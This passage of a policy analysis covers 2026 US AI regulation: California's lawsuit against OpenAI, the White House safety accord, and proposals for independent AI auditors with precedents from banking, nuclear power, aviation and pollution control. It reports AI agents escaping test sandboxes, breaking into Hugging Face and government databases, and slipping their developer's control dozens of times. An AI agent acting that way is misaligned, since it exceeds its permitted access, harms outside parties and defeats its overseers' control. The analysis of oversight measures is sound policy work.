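The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. It also describes later intrusions, including into foreign government databases containing health information. OpenAI had recently told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses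 the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but the complaint's heading cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. One likely reason is that these laws allow a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 provides only a modest fine for breaking a framework. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful.

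The number of escapes is probably the most important fact to emerge so far, and the state announced it after an investigation backed by subpoenas. SB 53's incident reports had not given the public any comparable figure. An amendment requiring reports of escapes from a test environment, even when no one is harmed, would fix much of this problem.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override both states' laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A federal agency could therefore set aside part of the law for a particular developer by contract, without a vote in Congress.

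Attempts at broader preemption have repeatedly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In a letter, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed this, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

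President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order relied on federal lawsuits and the threat of withholding money from states, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. It did not stop New York from finishing its law or California from suing OpenAI.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes that power, so overriding them on these terms could strengthen oversight of frontier models. By early December, Congress had not enacted a law overriding either statute.

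The effect of a federal bill would depend largely on which state laws it displaced. If it replaced only SB 53 and the RAISE Act with stricter duties, the public would lose little. If it also barred states from applying their general laws to AI developers, it could end a case like California's against OpenAI, which rests on laws much older than any AI statute.

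## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, with the Senate bill unfinished, President Trump and the leaders of six AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. Each company promised that its own staff, an outside auditor and its board would check its safety controls. Like the 2023 pledge, the accord carries no legal penalty.

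### The signatories and the absentees

The accord is a page of text and a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding".

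Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Both had signed the 2023 pledge and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. No foreign developer signed the accord. xAI, which had not joined the 2023 pledge, did sign.

Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord's text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a state dinner the week before. Stan adds that the dinner was for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and that Zuckerberg pitched the accord there. Meta had refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice, which also calls for outside evaluators. The two positions are easy to reconcile because the European code requires companies to report to a public regulator, while under the accord the auditor's findings go to the company's own board.

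### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company has to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
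2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a developer tests how well a model can hack in a sandbox with no internet access. An alarm that sounds when the model tries to get out belongs to the first layer. The internal team would set off the alarm deliberately to see whether anyone responds, and the auditor would independently repeat the exercise. If nobody responded, the board committee would hear about it and have to make sure the company fixed the problem.

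The wording about unintended access clearly reflects the summer's incidents, in which models from several signatories broke out of their tests. The accord might have helped in OpenAI's case, though it would not necessarily have revealed the unknown software flaw that the models used. OpenAI was slow to realise that its own test had caused the attack on Hugging Face, and a drill of this kind might have exposed its poor monitoring beforehand.

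The board committee could be even more valuable. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is harder for executives to withhold such warnings from directors who receive reports directly from safety staff.

### How it compares with risk control in banks

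The accord resembles the "three lines" model, which banks use to control risk. The first line is the people who take the risks, such as lending staff, who check whether a borrower is likely to repay. The second line is the risk managers and compliance officers, who set limits on lending and monitor whether the lending staff keep to them. The third line is the internal auditors, who test whether the first two are doing their jobs.

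The accord's internal controls correspond to the first line, but its internal team seems to combine the other two. The team both makes sure that the company fixes problems and judges whether the controls work. Banks separate these jobs because someone who helped to repair a control is a poor judge of the repair. Governance Authority's *Internal Audit Independence* explains that internal auditors also usually report to the board or its audit committee, which protects them from the managers they examine. The accord partly follows this principle because the team reports to the board committee, but it doesn't specify who appoints the head of the team or who can dismiss them.

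Banks also have three things that the accord does not provide. One is a set of recognised criteria for assessing controls. Companies commonly assess their controls over financial reporting against published criteria, such as those of COSO, an American body sponsored by accounting associations (Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting*), so an auditor can find a control deficient even when the company is satisfied with it.

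The second is a set of numerical minimum requirements. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank must fund at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets with shareholders' money, before various additions. A bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets therefore needs at least $4.5 billion of shareholders' money to absorb losses. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Developers cannot yet convert the results of a hacking test into an expected amount of damage, so an AI safety committee has less information for judging risk than a bank's risk committee does.

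The third is a public supervisor. American bank examiners can read confidential records and order a bank to correct weaknesses, and their agencies can fine it, remove its executives or close it. Under the accord, no official has the right to enter an AI company, read the auditor's report or order a change.

Banks still fail with all these layers of oversight in place. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after going without a chief risk officer for much of the previous year, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had acted too slowly. A company can fill every oversight role and still ignore the people in those roles. The bank's failure is more a reason to check whether the layers work than to do without them, but the accord leaves that checking entirely to people the company employs or hires.

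### The task force and its deadlines

The accord had no dates. At the signing, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House's AI task force, which seems to have taken on this role, formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC.

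On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
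| 31 December 2026 | Present a public roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance |

The accord's deadlines make it easier to check than the 2023 pledge, which had none. By New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask a company for its roadmap and the name of its auditor. But some of the steps are small. OpenAI already has a Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Officer, and either company might satisfy the first commitment by giving existing staff a new title.

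The last commitment is the least binding. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as writing that a company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee met in March could still say that it had aimed for January.

The order of the steps is also odd, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place. During that month, an auditor may have nothing definite to audit against. There could be a good reason for this order, since an experienced auditor might stop a company from adopting standards that nobody can test. But the auditor would then be judging controls against standards it had helped to write. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first report a year later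 without missing any of the dates.

### What the companies have yet to settle

The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. Suppose an auditor finds that a monitoring system misses one in five attempts by an AI agent to reach the internet. One company might treat this as a serious failure, while another might pass because its standard only requires catching three-quarters of attempts. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and update safety standards and best practices, so a common minimum could emerge, but it sets no date for one.

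Those meetings carry some antitrust risk because the accord gives the companies no exemption. A shared rule about when to withhold a model would be risky even though Trump signed the accord that directs them to meet.

The accord applies to companies "training and deploying" frontier models but does not define a frontier model, whereas California and the EU both use a threshold of computing power. The summer's break-ins happened during evaluations, but the accord's controls apply during training and deployment, and it is unclear whether they must cover every internal test. The separate promise about hacking probably fills that gap, because it applies whatever stage a model has reached.

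The accord does not require a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the task force. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, but the public will have little reason for confidence if it learns only that an audit took place. Publishing the full findings could expose weaknesses to attackers, but a company could still publish the scope of the audit, the standard the auditor used and the number of serious problems left unfixed.

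The accord's most important omission is the power to stop a release. The board committee must make sure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not require fixes before the model goes on sale. If an auditor reports a serious flaw a week before a launch, the chief executive could launch anyway and promise a repair within three months. The committee could object. A board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive, but a committee can do so only if the board has given it that power.

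The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, but the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertised an independent audit that never took place, the fact that the audit was voluntary would not be a defense. A company that hired a lenient auditor, however, would not have deceived anyone. The FTC's head is a vice chair of the task force, so he will know what the companies promised, but he serves an administration that prefers to let them regulate themselves.

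### The bills in Congress

During the same weeks, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reports that month described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws and allowed the federal government to block unsafe models.

The talks had run into difficulty well before the accord. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that the two sides disagreed about how far to go, and that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had raised her concerns in public. The bill was still the most likely route to a federal law that year.

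On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz wanted to move forward but acknowledged that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The committee could therefore take it up only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Cruz said this frustrated him.

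Another proposal would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models before release. The voluntary testing framework that followed Trump's June order allows at most 30 days, and the accord gives officials no access. A board with 45 days could run its own tests and would depend much less on an auditor chosen by the developer, but it would delay releases by about six weeks.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. In September they introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw superintelligent AI, usually defined as systems far more capable than people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's list of banned "precursor" traits would cover existing systems.

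### A step towards law or a substitute for it

Supporters of the accord can point to the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei, who had called for a slowdown that month, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Company frameworks have already moved from voluntary policies in 2023 to binding duties in California in 2026. If the companies spend 2027 learning what a useful audit involves, legislators will be able to write a more precise requirement.

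The sentence about codification, however, is weak evidence of a plan. The companies did not promise to support a law, and nobody has to reconsider the question by a set date or after a particular event. In 2023 the signatories at least said their pledge would last until regulation arrived, and President Biden issued a mandatory order on safety tests three months later. In the ten weeks after the 2026 accord, the administration adopted a charter for its task force and agreed on deadlines, but it did not turn any of the four layers into a rule.

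Members of the administration rarely described the accord as a first step. Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

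These remarks support the other reading, that the accord displaced a law, but the timing does not fit the simplest version, in which the accord caused the disagreement in the Senate talks. Those talks were in trouble by 11 September. If Gold's source is right, Zuckerberg began thinking about the accord around two weeks later, and the standstill became public hours before anyone signed.

The accord could have had less direct effects. Senators who knew that the White House disliked regulation had less reason to compromise on a bill that Trump might veto, though that was true with or without an accord. After the signing, an opponent of the bill could argue that the companies had already agreed to audits and that Congress should wait for the results. Moss and Carpenter call this kind of pressure corrosive if companies intend it and it works. The best evidence of such pressure would be a negotiator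 who gave the accord as a reason for dropping the bill, or a company that cited the accord while lobbying against a bill.

The accord most likely filled a gap that Congress had already left. It gave Trump something to announce five weeks before an election in which voters were worried about AI, and it gave the companies a response to the summer's incidents that required little of them. It may still make a statute seem less urgent to some legislators, depending largely on the audits. A company that passes a serious audit will use it to argue against regulation, while a scandal at an audited company would be a powerful argument for regulation.

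### The prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republican votes.

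Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, which would normally pass to Cantwell. That removes one obstacle to a stricter bill, but it may also deprive the bill of its most useful Republican advocate. Casar has already named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress.

The election may also have influenced the December deadlines. A White House that expects a hostile Congress has reason to show that its voluntary approach is working, as do the companies. A more ordinary explanation for the timing is that the task force had adopted its charter only seven weeks earlier.

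Even without a new law, the companies will face more scrutiny than they did when they signed. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The minimum standards and the board meetings are due on 31 January, a few weeks after Democrats take over the committees. A committee could then summon the auditors, demand their contracts and reports, and ask each company who has the authority to stop a release.

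## Outside auditors and private regulators under public supervision

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own outside auditor, and nobody licenses the auditor or checks its work. Several proposals would have the state license or supervise a private body, which would then do the detailed checking that few government offices have the staff to do.

Dean Ball proposed one such scheme in 2025. California considered a similar scheme in SB 813, a bill that became law in September 2026 in a much weaker form. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a single industry-funded regulator under a federal agency.

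| | Ball, 2025 | SB 813 as introduced, 2025 | SB 813 as signed, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses or supervises the private body | A commission of officials and appointees | The attorney general | The state's Government Operations Agency | A federal agency |
| Who pays it | Left open | Its clients | The company it assesses | The industry |
| What a company gains | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers | Protection from almost all injury lawsuits | Evidence it can use in court | One national standard |
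| What the state can revoke | The body's licence, and with it every client's protection | The body's designation | The auditor's designation | The state has a veto over the body's rules |

### Ball's trade of oversight for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a government commission license several competing private regulators, each with its own safety standards. Developers that choose to take part would pick a regulator and undergo a yearly audit. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for injuries or losses) when a customer misuses their model to harm someone else.

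If a criminal used a certified model to empty a hospital's bank account, the hospital could not recover the money from the developer by proving ordinary carelessness, but it could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection from liability would not have helped OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because no customer had misused its models.

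Ball argues that the law already treats other basic technologies this way. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. He also worries that without protection from such lawsuits, juries with no expertise would set the first AI safety standards case by case. The comparison with phones is imperfect because phone companies do not listen to calls, whereas AI developers already screen requests and refuse dangerous ones, so they can do more to prevent misuse. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are also among the most heavily regulated in America. His private regulators would therefore have to be strict enough to make up for the lawsuits that victims could no longer bring.

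One obvious risk is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Ball proposes a collective penalty to discourage this. If a private regulator ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their legal protection at once. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator.

That might work, but the penalty could be too severe to use. If one private regulator had certified four of the six leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Commissioners might well hesitate to revoke it, and the developers would know that. A graduated penalty, such as a fine on the private regulator, would be easier to impose.

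### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) notes that Fathom considered itself one of only a few organisations qualified to become a certifier under the bill.

The first version went much further than Ball's plan. It gave a defence against nearly all claims for injury or property damage, not just those arising from misuse, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company puts a certified self-driving system on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and a car kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer.

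Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, objected that the shield would be unjust if the standards were bad, and that companies following good standards would not need it. Courts can already count compliance with a good standard in a company's favour. A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, while independent experts can update their standards quickly and still answer to government. This is a reasonable argument for letting private experts write the standards, but it does not justify making an injured person lose a claim when the standards turn out to be inadequate.

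In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet had opposed the bill even with the original shield, partly because the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies.

By July 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission that would publish safety standards, but the final version had no commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) records the Chamber's objection that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other use of AI.

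California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The text, which the tracking service GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to decide how AI auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing these organizations for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

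No company has to hire one of these auditors. If someone later sues, a court may consider an audit but does not have to accept its conclusions. The law thus avoids the main objection to the 2025 bill but gives companies little reason to take part.

Defenders of SB 813 can reply that qualified auditors have to exist before a legislature can require companies to use them. Business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or professional rules. SB 813 could remove that argument against future mandates.

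In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. In June a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license auditors. Large developers would have to hire one twice a year, and CAISI could refer violations to the attorney general. SB 813 neither requires developers to submit to audits nor gives an official the power to act on a bad one.

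### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google has proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own safety framework. Each company would also have to attest before every major release that it had done so. Once FARO had adopted common standards, auditors could test models against those instead.

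Google wants three protections for companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings and plan fixes before the report became final, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. Each protection has a sensible purpose, such as keeping trade secrets safe, but together they could weaken the audit. An auditor who can see only standard documents, such as the model cards that companies already publish, cannot follow up a suspicion. Because the report would be confidential, the public would not learn what the auditor had found.

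In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body that would also test models itself. Developers would submit their models about 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, testing could become compulsory for any model on the American market. According to Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA for AI?*, the idea quickly gained support from David Sacks and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". The White House was considering a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises stock markets.

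Critics most often object that the regulated companies would pay the regulator and help run it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* adds that the plan lets Google help decide which harms deserve a special regulator.

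Google replies that a government agency would keep the final veto, and that industry money would pay for staff that government salaries could not attract. The second point matters a lot, because the people who can test a frontier model well could mostly earn far more by building one. But industry money does not have to pay for everything. Nguyen and colleagues propose that neutral funders pay for writing the safety standards, companies pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions run the tests. They would also tie each company's funding to several years of access to its models, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

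Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, as Hassabis proposed, but wanted a precise timetable for making them mandatory. Hassabis would make them mandatory only after they prove effective, which leaves room for companies to argue for years that the tests haven't met that condition.

### What an AI audit needs

All these schemes depend on somebody being able to audit an AI developer properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what that would take. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more demand for audits. The paper's requirements are still a useful test, because most come from established practice in fields such as accounting and aviation.

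An auditor first needs access to confidential information. The paper describes four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and largely trusts what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Spends months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | $1 million or more |
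| 3. High | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Looks for deliberate deception, as arms-control inspectors do | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Cost is not the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million a year.

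The auditor should look at the whole company. An auditor who examines only a public chatbot might correctly find that it is well protected but miss a stronger internal model with few safeguards. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during internal tests, which an audit of released products would not have covered.

An auditor also needs a standard to judge against. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for this, and a company's own framework may be too vague to use instead. They therefore want auditors to choose their own tests and decide what counts as failure, using published criteria where these exist.

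To stay independent, the lead auditor should own no shares in the company and not depend on it for much income. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to independence. This limit is hard to keep with so few frontier developers. If six companies paid equal shares of an auditor's fees, each would provide about 17%. The paper also calls for waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they assess.

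Finally, someone outside the company has to learn the audit's result. The paper proposes sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, with a shorter version for the public. The public version should state what the auditor examined, how confident it is and what it concluded. Because models change often, each conclusion should lapse when the facts behind it change, such as when the company gives a model access to new tools.

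### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these audits were close to worthless. The reported readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent staff who took the same measurements found that 59% did.

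The researchers and the regulator then ran a randomised trial with 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
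- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' emissions vary). The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose when the regulator had accurate information. In 2015 the regulator added random assignment to its general audit rules.

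The trial tested the changes as a package, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Some would be easier to copy in AI than others. Random assignment is less effective with only six developers and perhaps a dozen capable auditors, because an auditor who is harsh one year may face the same company again two years later. A central fund would work just as well with six companies as with the 473 in the trial.

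Repeat measurements may be the most useful idea, but they are harder in AI. A particulate reading can be compared with a legal limit, while two competent teams can disagree about how well a model hacks because one wrote better prompts. A second team could still repeat a sample of the first team's tests and report any large difference. CAISI or UK AISI could do this, since both already test models. An auditor who expected such a check would have a reason to be thorough even if the company was paying for the audit.

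### INPO and the nuclear regulator behind it

Supporters of industry self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. INPO then discusses the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

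*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, explains that the companies took this seriously because they believed another major accident anywhere could close the whole industry. By law, they also share the cost of a large nuclear accident, whoever causes it. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges higher premiums to companies with poor inspection grades.

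Even so, peer pressure sometimes needed the backing of a public regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning report, and the company's top two executives soon left.

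Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the two decades after 1979, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules then, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. Both INPO and the regulator missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

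Like the nuclear companies, AI developers are few, understand each other's technology, and would be hurt by a disaster at any one of them. But American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company lost little by teaching another how to run a safer plant. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete for the same customers. AI developers also have no shared duty to pay for each other's accidents, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. INPO keeps its inspection reports from the public, which is easier to accept when a public regulator inspects the same plants.

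### FINRA and compulsory membership

FINRA, the body Hassabis wants to copy, has more formal power than INPO. Brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to join it, and their fees and fines pay for it. It can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

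FINRA's critics think it still goes easy on the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply fully. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that handle disputes with brokers, so it may have an interest in finding bad ones, but it based its count on public records.

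An AI version of FINRA would probably have a worse problem with independence. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and lose little of its fee income. A body with six members could lose a sixth of its income by expelling one, along with access to some of the most important models.

FINRA also depends legally on the SEC's supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use on its own. A private AI regulator that could keep models off the market would need a similar public check. Congress would have to provide for one, so the plan still requires a statute.

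### Responsible Care and the absence of penalties

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much less verification and enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles that all its members had to adopt. For years nobody outside the companies verified that they followed the principles, and the association did not expel members that ignored them.

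*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members and non-members using federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, a programme like this attracts companies that want the reputation without doing the work.

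Later research is less one-sided. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. But in a companion study, they found that it reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that companies followed the advice that also saved them money, since an explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills some of its workers, while air pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

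If AI developers behave the same way, voluntary standards should work best against theft of model weights, which would hurt the developer directly, and less well against harms that fall mainly on strangers, such as a customer's use of a model to attack a hospital. Outside enforcement is most needed for harms to strangers, yet the legal protection Ball proposes would remove some of the existing pressure on developers to prevent them.

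### Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

Public supervision can also fail when the supervisor delegates too much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the certification work itself would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. American aviation became extremely safe while this arrangement was in place.

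By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. During development, Boeing greatly increased the power of software that could push the plane's nose down, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020). These employees depended on Boeing for their careers even while they acted for the government. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gives the FAA more say over who does this work and forbids companies from interfering with the employees who do it.

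In June 2026 Dario Amodei named the FAA as a model for AI regulation, with compulsory tests by qualified third parties and a power to block unsafe releases. His plan would avoid part of Boeing's problem, since the testers would not work for the developer. The government would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a tester had missed something. It is far from certain that CAISI, which would license auditors under the draft Great American AI Act, will have them. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A supervisor that turns away people with industry experience will struggle to find staff who can judge the auditors' work.

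### The conditions that AI meets so far

By December 2026, the AI industry had some of the conditions that had made the better precedents work. The leading developers can easily afford audits, and several organisations know how to carry out at least a limited one. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their proposed levels. Anthropic has also asked governments to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so at least one developer accepts in principle that companies should not pay their auditors directly.

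Auditors' access to AI models is improving but depends heavily on where they work. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access to a model and may appoint independent experts to evaluate it. In the United States, an outside auditor generally sees only what the company agrees to show. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators had no better access than ordinary users.

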